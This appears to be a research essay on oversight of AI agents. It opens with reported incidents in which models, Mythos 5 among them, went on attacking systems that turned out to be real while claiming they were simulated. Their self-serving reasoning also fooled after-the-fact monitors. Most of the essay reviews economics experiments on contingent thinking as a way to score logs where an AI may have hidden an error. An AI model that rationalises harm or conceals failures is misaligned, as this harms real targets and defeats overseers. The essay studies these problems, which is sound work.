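| **Systems were simulated** | Acceptable | Reckless but harmless |
| **Systems were real** | An accident, mainly the testers' fault | Reckless and harmful |

Network records can establish what was true, but what the AI believed is much harder to establish. In July, Anthropic placed its first three incidents close to the "accident" case because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

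Its main concern was Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. This comparison is a little unfair because the copies lacked the earlier context, including the testers' assurance that there was no internet access, and someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change their mind.

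Other experiments don't have this weakness. Anthropic reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that its surroundings were real. The share of runs in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing the original plan.

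The model also didn't need to be sure that its target was real for stopping to be the right choice. When the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, it answered 5%. With the values from the backup example, +1 for progress in a simulation and −100 for harm to a real system, going ahead at 5% has an expected value of −4.05. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. With the same values, continuing would still have been wrong at any probability above about 1%.

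In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model in the AISI incident could reasonably have inferred that its target was simulated. They identified 15 types of invalid argument in models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that a programmer used AI coding tools as evidence that the programmer was an AI, although many human programmers use them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. The researchers also edited the model's notes on its earlier work to make clear that the person was real. With 16 such clarifications, the model still continued in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually said that continuing would harm a real person.

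This is a reason to define the case by the AI's evidence rather than its belief. If an AI is excused whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated, training will favour an AI that believes this whenever it is convenient. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training did something like this by favouring models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though their evidence is indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. The excuse can also fool whoever resolves the case. Anthropic's newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

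The other incidents fit the table less neatly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The important question for that model was whether it had permission, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission.

An AI's choices are partly random, so a single episode can make it look better than it is, even when the verdict accounts for everything it knew. In one episode that looks like good conduct, an unreleased research model recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

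The "reckless but harmless" case matters most for later tests, which researchers run in simulations so that nobody gets hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, since models also say this when it is false. The hardest model to judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which said in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. It was right, so its actions could not have done any harm, and it had grounds for believing this. But its actions were still outside the limits of its task, and the researchers could not tell whether it would have respected those limits on the real internet.

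## Whether splitting a question into cases improves the answer

People often give a single verdict without thinking through each case, so splitting a question into cases might improve their answers. An overseer who reasoned perfectly would gain nothing from the split, because they would already have considered every case. Economists have studied this by giving people the same problem in two wordings, one of which asks them to suppose something first. No published experiment appears to have tried this with human overseers of an AI. But many of the economists' problems have a best answer, unlike questions that ask for a verdict on an AI's behaviour, so we can tell whether splitting the question improved people's answers or only changed them.

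*Contingent thinking* means working out what an action would lead to in each possible situation. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, survey experiments on how people fail at it. They count a mistake as a failure of contingent thinking only if the person chooses well once the question directs them to the possibilities that matter.

### The sure-thing principle

Suppose two options give the same result if some event happens. According to the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a person who would prefer one of them assuming the event does not happen should also prefer it when they don't know whether it will happen.

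This sounds obvious, but people often violate it. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the participant chooses between bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Yellow or blue | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Yellow | $0 | $10 | $0 |

When betting on the color of a drawn ball, many people prefer "yellow or blue" to "red or blue", but also prefer "red" to "yellow". Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961. In each choice, both bets pay the same if the ball is blue, so only red and yellow should matter, and both choices reduce to red against yellow. The usual explanation is that people dislike unknown odds, and they know how many balls win for the bets they prefer: exactly 60 for "yellow or blue" and 30 for "red".

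Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested whether people fail to imagine that the ball is not blue. Their contingent wording told participants what they would receive if the ball was blue, then asked which bet they wanted if it was red or yellow. Participants had to commit before the draw, so their information and payoffs were the same as those of people who saw the standard wording. The share whose two choices conflicted was 57.7% with the standard wording and 27.8% with the contingent wording.

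The researchers did the same with four other problems, using 1,164 participants in all. Two were versions of the Allais paradox, in which people choose between a safe prize and a larger but riskier one, and many reverse their choice after a change that affects both options equally. The third was an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and many people bid too much, and the fourth was a committee vote. The table shows how many people chose inconsistently or, in the auction and the vote, picked an option that could never do better than the alternative and sometimes did worse.

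| Problem | Standard wording | Contingent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, changing a prize common to both options | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Allais, scaling down the chances of winning | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Auction | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Committee vote | 84.8% | 46.0% |

The contingent wording cut the rate by about half in every problem but one, where the increase was not statistically significant.

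Each person in that comparison saw only one of the two wordings. Another 131 people answered both wordings of all five problems. The share who violated the sure-thing principle, by answering the two wordings differently, ranged from 19.9% in the auction to 72.5% with Ellsberg's urn. Not all of these changes were improvements. With the urn, 36.6% of people went from inconsistent to consistent choices, but 13% did the reverse. In the vote, 42% went from the wrong answer to the right one, and 3.8% went from right to wrong.

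Consistent choices are not obviously correct in the urn problem, since a person may have good reason to avoid unknown odds. But Esponda and Vespa found some evidence that choices made under the contingent wording reflect what people want more accurately. They gave 119 people several versions of each problem. With the contingent wording, people who chose consistently in the urn problem also tended to do so in the Allais problem, which rests on the same principle (the correlation was 0.48). With the standard wording, they found no significant relationship. This matters for verdicts on AI behaviour because, when there is no right answer to compare a verdict with, a developer can check little about an overseer's values except whether they stay the same from one log to the next.

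In the contingent wording, Esponda and Vespa told people when their choice would matter and asked them to choose as if they were in that situation. To separate the effects of these two steps, they gave 71 people a third wording of the urn problem and the vote. It explained when the choice would matter and what participants would receive otherwise, but then asked the ordinary question. The error rates were 43.7% for the urn and 77.5% for the vote. Neither was significantly lower than with the standard wording, and both were significantly higher than with the contingent one. The sample was small, and the urn error rate fell nearly half as much as it did with the contingent wording, so the explanation may have helped a little. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from having people choose as if they were in the situation where their choice matters.

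These results suggest that adding a reminder to the single question, such as "An empty log can conceal an error," would help much less than asking for a conditional verdict, such as "Suppose the empty log does conceal an error. How good was the AI's behaviour?"

### A vote that matters in only one case

The committee vote had the highest error rate. A jar contains seven red balls and three blue ones, and someone draws a ball without showing it. The participant and two computers then vote on its colour as a committee, and the participant wins a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red, and the other always votes for the ball's true colour. The participant knows all of this.

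| Ball | Chance | Computers' votes | Participant votes red | Participant votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | Red, red | Prize | Prize |
| Blue | 30% | Red, blue | No prize | Prize |

If the ball is red, the computers already form a majority for red. The participant's vote decides the result only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue. Voting blue therefore wins every time, while voting red wins 70% of the time.

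Most participants chose the more common colour, and only about 15% voted blue. When they were told that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, and were asked how they would vote in that case, 54% voted blue.

Niederle and Vespa compare this with an earlier experiment by Esponda and Vespa, in which participants did a slightly different version of the task and saw the computers' votes before casting their own. About three quarters voted correctly when they knew their vote was decisive, so most people could work out what the computers' disagreement meant. But when the same people went back to voting without seeing the computers' votes, only 20% voted correctly, even after much practice. An overseer who has judged hundreds of logs case by case might also go back to its earlier way of judging when asked for a single verdict.

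The contingent wording gave participants no new facts, so it could only help them realise what they could already work out from the information they had. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model this kind of improvement separately from the improvement that comes from learning something new. 46% of participants still voted for the wrong colour.

A game in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) suggests why some people need more than a supposition. A computer and a participant each draw an apple from a barrel and put it back. The barrel contains either only good apples or some bad ones. The computer chooses first and refuses the barrel only if it drew a bad apple. The participant can therefore get the barrel only if it contains bad apples, and should always refuse it. About a third of participants did better when they saw the computer refuse first than when they had to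 imagine it. The rest behaved the same way in both versions, split equally between those who refused the barrel and those who relied on their own apple. The people who relied on their own apple drew no conclusion from the computer's refusal even when they saw it. When Louis analysed the data with a statistical model that allows for mixed ways of reasoning, this group was a majority.

If overseers don't know what a fact means, asking them to suppose it won't help unless the question also explains it. For example, an overseer asked to "suppose the command ended in `2>/dev/null` and the installation failed" has to work out that the user saw no warning. The question could instead say, "Suppose the installation failed and the AI hid this from the user."

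Ellis and Spiegler (2026) model this difficulty formally in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*. In their model, people reason in steps from one fact to the next, but may take fewer steps from something they suppose than from something they have observed. In one example, an auction bidder can take two steps from their own bid but none from the supposition that they win. They therefore fail to see that winning would mean the rival had bid low, probably because the rival had reason to think the item was worth little.

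If overseers reason like this, an overseer who supposes a hidden failure may judge the failure without considering the user, who might spend an afternoon trying to use software that isn't there. The developer could state that consequence in the question. But the more a case describes how things turned out, the greater the risk of the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, so the description should include only consequences the AI could have foreseen.

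### One uncertain company or two real ones

An overseer who has to give the empty log a single score must consider both cases, whereas the voter can ignore one of them. In this respect, the overseer's problem is closer to one studied in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019).

A company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more than that to the buyer. The buyer makes an offer without knowing the value. A computer plays the owner and accepts any offer at least as high as the company's value to the owner.

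| Offer | Buyer's profit if worth 20 | Buyer's profit if worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 (no sale) | 5 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −15 |

Unless they enjoy risk a great deal, buyers should offer 20. Many offer 120.

The researchers gave this problem to 188 people recruited online. Another 183 faced a version in which both companies existed and a single offer went to both owners. In that version, an offer of 20 earned 10 for certain, and an offer of 120 lost 30. The researchers doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that the average profits matched. Nobody received feedback.

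A participant counted as consistently optimal if they made the low offer in the last five of 20 such rounds, in which the values varied, and then made the high offer in five further rounds, where the two values were so close that the high offer was best. This standard was met by 19.5% of participants with one uncertain company and 41.5% with two real companies. The gap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for participants' choices between equivalent lotteries, so a taste for risk does not explain it.

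The improvement looks smaller when one counts individual offers. According to the *Online Appendices for "Failures in Contingent Reasoning"*, 42.7% of offers were optimal with one uncertain company and 53.9% with two real ones. The doubling is therefore partly due to the strict standard of consistency.

Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also tested people who knew the value of a single company. Comparing all three versions, they estimate that about half of the difficulty comes from uncertainty and the rest from having two values to consider. Participants' advice to future buyers suggests how uncertainty impairs reasoning. Those who had faced two real companies were much more likely to mention all four combinations of offer and value. Those who made the high offer to one company of uncertain value tended to mention the possible gain of 60 and ignore the possible loss of 90. An overseer who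 gives an empty log a 0 because the AI probably did not try makes a similar mistake.

Making both companies real removes the risk and so changes the problem itself, whereas Esponda and Vespa changed only the wording. But the same approach suggests a way to improve single verdicts when nobody can resolve individual episodes. The developer could replace a single log and a stated 10% chance of a hidden error with this prompt: "Here are ten episodes with the same empty log. In one the AI hid an error, and in nine it did not try. What score should all ten receive?" The overseer is then told that a hidden error happened, which should make it harder to ignore. The developer would need a good estimate of the rate of hidden errors, and the method is untested with overseers.

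A simpler change is to ask the overseer what it believes about the hidden part before asking for its verdict. Niederle and Vespa cite an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Players who had to predict the other player's move were much less likely to cooperate. In some other games, however, asking for predictions made no detectable difference.

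The company problem also shows that answers to separate cases can be correct and still be hard to combine. A buyer who supposes that the company is worth 20 should offer 20, and one who supposes that it is worth 120 should offer 120. Neither answer settles what to offer when the value is unknown. An offer of 70, halfway between the two, loses 40 if the company is worth 20 and buys nothing if it is worth 120. Its average profit is −20, which is worse than that of either original offer. The buyer has to average each offer's profit over the two possible values, then choose the offer with the highest average.

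The same applies to verdicts given as comparisons. If an overseer's preference between two runs reverses from one case to the other, the developer can't combine the two answers into a provisional judgment without knowing how strong each preference is. So a developer who might have to use the verdicts before anyone knows which case is true should ask for scores, or collect enough comparisons to estimate them.

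### Splitting and recombining probabilities

Psychologists and forecasters have a longer history of splitting questions, mostly to get better estimates of probabilities. Suppose we want the probability of an event $E$. We can ask for it directly, or choose a related event $C$, ask three easier questions and combine the answers:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + \big(1 - P(C)\big)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

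In two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by splitting them into cases. The estimates recombined from the cases were more accurate than the direct ones, and changed less when the students answered again. The improvement seems to come largely from the arithmetic of recombining, which averages out random errors and moderates estimates that are too extreme.

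Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, had already derived how the random error in a recombined estimate depends on its parts. A simplified calculation shows the main effects. Let $w$ be the probability of $C$, and $a$ and $b$ the probabilities of $E$ with and without it. If the errors are independent, with standard deviation $\tau$ for $w$ and $\sigma$ for both $a$ and $b$, the variance of the result is approximately

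$$w^2\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma^2 + (a-b)^2\tau^2$$

Suppose every estimate, including a direct one, has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If $w$ is 50%, $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 40%, splitting the question reduces the standard deviation to about 7 points. But if $w$ is 90%, $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 20%, it rises to about 11. Almost all the weight falls on one conditional estimate, so there is little averaging. The two conditional estimates are also further apart, so an error in $w$ changes the answer more.

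The empty log resembles the unfavourable example because one case is much more likely than the other and their values are far apart. If the overseer's suspicion is wrong by 10 percentage points, the recombined verdict is wrong by 0.5, which is as large as the correct verdict at 10% suspicion.

More cases do not always help either. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) models how the quality of the separate estimates changes as their number grows. Depending on the circumstances, splitting a forecast is worthwhile with any number of cases, with none, or only with a number near the best one.

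Errors accumulate faster when people multiply the parts instead of averaging them. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts that the researchers then combined. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and combined estimates by a factor of 1.9. The method reduced error for most of the very large quantities, for which people had little intuition, but usually increased it for smaller ones. For the annual number of Argentine immigrants, the typical error rose from a factor of about 5 to about 47, probably because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total.

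MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. An overseer who overestimated both the chance of a hidden error and the harm it would cause by 20% would overestimate the expected harm by 44%. Averaging doesn't compound errors in this way. If the weights are right and every conditional estimate is 20% too high, the average is also 20% too high.

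The evidence on splitting forecasts is limited. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on an online forum, quotes a 2006 review that found only a few studies with a control group that made the forecast without splitting it. According to the review, splitting can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. Both could happen with conditional verdicts, because few overseers will have seen many hidden failures and a complicated log could require dozens of answers.

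### When the overseer does not have to combine the cases

Participants in the company experiment had to choose one offer for both possible values, and the students' conditional estimates were useful only once someone had weighted them by how likely each case was. Conditional verdicts on an AI's behaviour don't need weighting if someone can find out which case is true, so it does no harm if the overseer suspects the wrong one.

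However, resolution also gives up the benefit of averaging. Suppose each conditional verdict has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The average of two equally likely cases would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, but a resolved verdict would still have a standard deviation of one. If the developer stores that verdict and applies it to 1,000 logs, all the scores contain the same error. Asking four overseers about each case and averaging their answers would halve the standard deviation but would not remove a mistake they all share.

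An overseer's single verdict is harder to interpret when it conflicts with their conditional ones, as when they score the empty log −2 although their answers to the separate cases average −0.5. The voting experiment gives some reason to trust the conditional verdicts. Participants who answered the two wordings differently were usually right when asked about the decisive case and wrong otherwise, though more than a third of all participants got both wrong. But the −2 could also reflect a value the overseer holds, such as an objection to an AI leaving them guessing, whatever it did.

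Esponda and Vespa consider a similar defence of their participants, who might have preferred to consider the whole situation at once. They reply that participants could still have done so under the contingent wording, yet many changed their answers, though they do not regard the question as settled. A developer could ask the overseer directly whether an uninformative log deserves its own penalty. If the overseer thinks it does, it can lower its verdicts on both cases.

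The experiments also don't show how well people split complicated questions. The researchers knew which possibilities mattered and could describe them in a sentence. Niederle and Vespa note that most of the evidence comes from the laboratory, and that we can only speculate about whether the same failures occur in more complex problems. An overseer with a long log has more possibilities to overlook, so asking about each case separately could help more than it did in the laboratory. But each case would also be harder to imagine accurately.

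To measure the reasoning problem separately from disagreements about values, a developer could give overseers the values in the running example and tell them that 10% of empty logs hide an error. Half of the overseers would score the empty log directly, where the correct score is −0.5. The other half would score each case, and the developer would calculate the average. If many direct scores were close to 0, those overseers would be neglecting the hidden error despite knowing its value and probability.

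## Whether verdicts on imagined states match verdicts on known ones

An overseer may reason well about an imagined failure and still judge it differently from a real one. The −5 a developer stores for "the AI tried, failed and hid the error" would then differ from the score the same overseer would give after reading the command history. Experimental economists have measured a similar gap many times, because they also choose whether to ask people about every possibility in advance or only about the one that occurs.

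### The strategy method

In many economic experiments, one player moves and another responds. Under the *direct-response method*, the responder sees the first player's move and then chooses. Under the *strategy method*, the responder decides in advance what to do after each possible move, and the experimenter carries out the decision that matches the actual move. These advance decisions work like conditional verdicts with resolution, and direct responses work like informed verdicts.

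The strategy method's main attraction is that it produces data on rare events. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which the first player could settle for equal payments or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only five of 66 first players handed over the choice, so direct responses would have yielded just five answers from second players. The strategy method yielded 66. A developer who wants verdicts on a rare kind of misconduct has the same reason to ask for them in advance.

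The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967 in a more elaborate form. His participants first played the game with direct responses until they understood it. They then wrote a complete plan, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. Most later experimenters have dropped the practice rounds and the discussion.

Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. This is mildly reassuring, but small experiments can easily miss a real difference, so the sixteen null results do not show that the methods are equivalent. Some of the tests were also weak. In one, people decided how much insurance to buy at each level of wealth they might receive, then learned the true level and could change their minds. Only two of 63 did, but that might just be because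 people dislike changing their decisions.

The survey found clear differences in four of the 13 comparisons where responders considered at most two possibilities, and in none of the 16 with three or more. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since people should imagine two possibilities more vividly than twenty and so answer more as they would in real life. The empty log has two cases, so it belongs with the comparisons where differences were more common.

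### Punishing an imagined offence

The clearest pattern in the survey concerns punishment. These are the rates from three of the experiments:

| What the responder could punish | Strategy method | Direct response |
|---|---|---|
| An unkind choice after a misleading message | 28% | 56% |
| An unkind choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| A selfish choice, when punishment was cheap | 0% | 42% |
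| An unequal offer | 30% | 44% |

Two other experiments found the same tendency, so direct responders punished more in all five experiments. Brandts and Charness calculate that this would happen by chance one time in 32. But they looked for several patterns in the same studies, which made it more likely that one would seem significant.

The same researchers' earlier experiment with messages is the closest to a hidden error. One player announced what they intended to do, both players then chose at the same time, and the second player could pay to punish the first. People who had only imagined the deception punished it half as often as people who had just experienced it.

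Suppose the overseer halves the penalty for a hidden error, from −5 to −2.5, when it only imagines the error. That is still worse than the −1 for a visible error, so a developer who always finds out the truth would still discourage hiding. But hiding now scores better than showing the error if resolution misses more than 60% of hidden failures, down from 80%. A developer who relies on random audits and a trusting overseer must audit more than one episode in four, up from one in nine.

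Part of the problem is that the overseer sees a visible error in a real log but only imagines a hidden one, so any softening from imagining applies only to the worse offence. In the experiment with messages, responders punished deception about twice as often as honest unkindness under both methods, even though the level of punishment changed. This suggests that a developer could keep the ratio of penalties roughly stable by asking for the verdict on a visible error as an imagined case too. If imagining halved both penalties, to −0.5 and −2.5, hiding would again score better only if resolution missed more than 80% of hidden failures.

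Overseers also differ from the players in these games, who were the victims of the behaviour they punished and usually had to pay to punish it. An overseer whose job is to read logs may feel little anger at a real hidden error. If so, their verdict on an imagined error would be only slightly softer than their verdict on a real one. And if anger does explain the gap, the angrier verdict isn't obviously the better one to train on.

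A much larger experiment found no such softening. Chen and Roel (2019), in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, preregistered a test of whether people can suppose one case while expecting another. They thought a responder who expects selfishness might respond coldly even to a supposed act of kindness. Similarly, an overseer who suspects an AI of hiding errors could mark it down even when asked to suppose that it did not try to hide any.

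Their participants played two games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player responds to the first player's choice. The other was a small version of the ultimatum game, in which the first player offers a fair or unfair split of some money and the second player accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Some responders used the strategy method and others responded directly. Within each group, some read about earlier experiments in which most first players had been selfish, and others about experiments in which most had not. Chen and Roel planned for three times as many people in the direct-response groups, because each direct responder gives only one answer and some first moves are much rarer than others.

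*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports results from over 8,000 people. The strategy method did not seem to change how often responders rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. But it made them less likely to reward betrayal or reject fair offers, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. If expectations about one case had influenced answers about another, we would expect the strategy method to produce more of these odd answers.

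Rejecting an unfair offer is a punishment, so this counts against the pattern in the five older studies. I'm not sure it settles the matter, though, because the games had neutral wording and may have provoked little anger.

### When one answer affects another

*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* (Chen and Schonger, 2023) objects to the strategy method, which asks people to decide in advance for each possible case, on theoretical grounds. If people care only about money, this is equivalent to asking them once the case is known, because their answer for a case that does not arise never affects anyone's payment. But that answer can affect how people feel about themselves.

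In their example, a responder will receive an offer of either 10 or 25 out of 50. The responder takes some pride in not being a person who accepts unfair offers. This pride is worth 3, and the responder loses it by accepting the offer of 10 or by committing to accept it. If the offer of 10 arrives, accepting is worth 10 and rejecting is worth 3, so the responder accepts.

Now suppose the responder has to commit in advance, and thinks there is a 20% chance of the low offer. Committing to accept either offer is worth

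$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 25 = 22$$

and committing to reject the low one is worth

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times (25 + 3) = 23$$

The responder therefore promises to reject a low offer they would accept if it came. The promise preserves their pride whichever offer arrives, but costs them money only if the offer is low. With these values, they will make the promise whenever they think the chance of a low offer is below 30%.

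Similarly, an overseer who likes to think of themselves as strict might give a hidden error −10 while believing that the AI did not try, since the severe answer will probably have no effect. Faced with a real hidden error, they might give −5. Chen and Schonger show that the two methods are equivalent if people value each outcome the same way under both, apart from a change of scale or a constant. For an overseer, it would be enough to care about each verdict only if its case is true. This condition fails if they care how their answers look as a set.

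The example predicts more punishment under the strategy method, and the same researchers observed it. In the first experiment in Chen and Schonger's *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, 156 people recruited online played an ultimatum game over 50 cents. Direct responders accepted about 92% of offers, compared with about 72% for responders who used the strategy method. The players making the offers did not know which method the responder would use, so the method could not have influenced their offers.

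A laboratory experiment with 418 people gave a similar result. After adjusting for offer size, the acceptance rate was 18 percentage points lower under the strategy method. The gap grew to 27 points when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent", though the increase may have been due to chance. The gap remained when Chen and Schonger looked only at offers of 40% or 50%, the most common ones, so the strategy method does not look harsher only because it also collects answers about insulting offers that nobody makes. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, people who used the strategy method also took more points away from those who had betrayed the group.

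In a trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Second players who responded directly to the actual amount sent returned $1.85 for each dollar, while those who answered in advance returned $0.66. The survey by Brandts and Charness found four clear differences, one of them in a trust game where direct responders also returned more. These results fit the idea that people react more strongly to real events than to imagined ones, whether the event is a kindness or an offence. The ultimatum experiments of Chen and Schonger do not fit it, because people in them reacted more strongly to imagined offers than to real ones.

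So imagined misconduct drew less punishment in the older studies, about the same in the largest experiment, and more in these. A developer can't correct for the gap by multiplying every conditional verdict by a fixed number, because even its direction is uncertain.

Asking people for a verdict on each possible case can also change the standard they apply. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* focuses on social norms rather than self-image, which was Chen and Schonger's concern.

 

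Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, had 1,088 people in Germany decide how much of €10 to give to another player, who would receive double. Participants said what they expected the other player to give and chose a single amount. They then chose an amount for each sum the other player might give. The single choices averaged €5.94, but when participants answered for the sum they had said they expected, they gave an average of €4.72. In a second study, people considered it most appropriate for someone making a single choice to give half, and for someone answering a list of cases to match the other player. Everyone in the first study made the single choice first, so the order may have contributed to the gap.

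A list of cases could have a similar effect on overseers. They may think about what the user needed when asked "How good was the AI's behaviour?", but may compare the cases with each other when shown two side by side. An AI that did not try looks good beside one that hid an error, even if it should have tried.

### Imagining a clue

In all these games, the supposed move was a fact, and the responder only had to decide how to react to it. Sometimes the supposition is a clue, and people have to work out what it implies. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested how well people do this when they imagine the clue instead of seeing it.

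Each participant saw the contents of two bags of blue and orange balls. A computer picked one of the bags at random, with equal chances, and drew a ball from it. The participant then estimated the probability that the ball came from each bag, and had a better chance of a £2 bonus the closer they were to the truth. There were three groups of 150 people:

- One group saw the colour of the ball before answering.
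- Another group did not see the ball, and answered for one colour that the experimenters named, such as "suppose the ball is blue".
- The remaining group did not see the ball either, and answered for both colours on the same screen.

Everyone did this ten times, with different contents each time. In one version, 30% of the balls in bag A were blue, and 95% of those in bag B. Because the bags are equally likely, the correct answers are

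$$P(B \mid \text{blue}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.30} = 76\%$$

$$P(A \mid \text{orange}) = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.05} \approx 93\%$$

An orange ball is much stronger evidence than a blue one because bag B contains hardly any orange balls. Aina and colleagues call such a pair of signals asymmetric. In a symmetric version, 15% of the balls in bag A and 85% of those in bag B were blue, so there is an 85% chance that a blue ball came from B and an 85% chance that an orange ball came from A.

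People who saw the ball were wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average. The table shows how much larger the error was in the other groups:

| Group | All versions | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined one colour | +4.0 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Imagined both colours | +2.4 | +1.0 | +3.3 |

Imagining a single colour therefore raised the error by more than half, and imagining both raised it by a third. The 1.0 for both colours in symmetric versions was not statistically significant, so seeing the cases together seems to have cancelled the harm in those versions. Seeing them together had no detectable effect in the asymmetric versions.

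The errors were mostly in the direction of caution. Researchers describe this with an exponent $\alpha$ on the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{signal})}{P(B \mid \text{signal})} = \left(\frac{P(\text{signal} \mid A)}{P(\text{signal} \mid B)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A perfect reasoner has an exponent of 1. The estimated exponent was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who imagined both colours and 0.63 for those who imagined one, though the first two did not differ significantly. In the example, the orange ball favours bag A by 14 to 1, so the correct probability for bag A is 93%. An exponent of 0.76 lowers it to 88%, and 0.63 lowers it to 84%.

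Seeing both colours together also led some people to wrongly give nearly the same answer for both, as if the bags were mirror images. This happened in 14.1% of the asymmetric pairs. Someone who correctly works out 76% for the blue ball and repeats it for the orange one gets the orange one wrong by 17 points. These copied answers account for the whole increase in error as the versions became more asymmetric.

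Imagining one colour also made people less consistent. Aina and colleagues repeated two of the versions with the bags swapped, which let them combine a person's answers for blue and orange. In 14% of the combinations from people who imagined one colour, the person took both colours as evidence for the same bag, which a coherent reasoner could not do. The figure was 6% for people who saw the ball and 8% for those who imagined both colours.

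Lack of effort might explain the result, because answers about a colour that the computer did not draw earned a fixed payment regardless of accuracy, and conditional questions are known to give people little incentive to answer carefully about rare cases. But people who imagined one colour spent slightly longer on each round than those who saw the ball (31 seconds against 27) and found the task harder. The result also surprised specialists. Of 38 academic experts who made predictions, only one expected people who answered for both colours to be less accurate than those who saw the ball, while 14 expected them to be more accurate and 23 expected no difference.

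These results are compatible with the finding that contingent wording improves people's choices. Esponda and Vespa compared a supposition with an ordinary question about an uncertain situation, whereas Aina and colleagues compared a supposition with an observed fact. A conditional verdict could therefore be better than a single verdict on an uncertain situation but worse than a verdict given when the fact is known.

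### Facts and clues in verdicts

"Suppose the AI tried, failed and hid the error" describes everything that matters in the running example. The overseer has nothing to infer and only has to judge how bad it was, so the errors in the experiment with bags should not arise. The evidence on punishment is more relevant to this verdict.

"Suppose our monitoring software flags this log" is different because a flag is a clue, like the colour of a ball. A flag usually changes the probability of a hidden error more than the absence of one does. For example, if 10% of empty logs conceal an error, and the software flags half of those and 2% of the empty logs where the AI did not try, the probability of a hidden error is about 74% with a flag and 5% without one. With values of −5 for a hidden error and 0 for not trying, the correct verdicts are about −3.7 and −0.3. Half of the hidden errors get a flag,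 so hiding an error scores −2.0 on average.

If the exponent of 0.63 also applies here, an overseer who underreacts to an imagined flag will put the chance of a hidden error at 46% with a flag and 7% without one, and their verdicts will be −2.3 and −0.3. Hiding an error then scores −1.3 on average, only slightly worse than the −1 for showing it. Waiting for a real flag would help only partly, since people who saw the ball also underreacted.

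The developer can avoid the problem by not asking the overseer to interpret the flag. The overseer only gives verdicts of −5 and 0 on the two facts, and the developer uses a formula to calculate the probability of each fact from the software's known error rates. This requires reliable error rates, which a developer can measure on staged failures but may not know for an AI that has learned to evade the software.

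An overseer asked to suppose only that the AI hid an error may also infer from the concealment that the error was serious, which is another reason to split hidden failures into harmless and damaging cases.

### Showing the cases side by side

The experiment with bags gives developers a reason to put all the cases on one screen. People who answered for both colours were more consistent than those who answered for one, and in symmetric versions they were also more accurate. With practice, their error fell by about 0.3 percentage points per round, while the error of people who imagined one colour rose by about 0.4.

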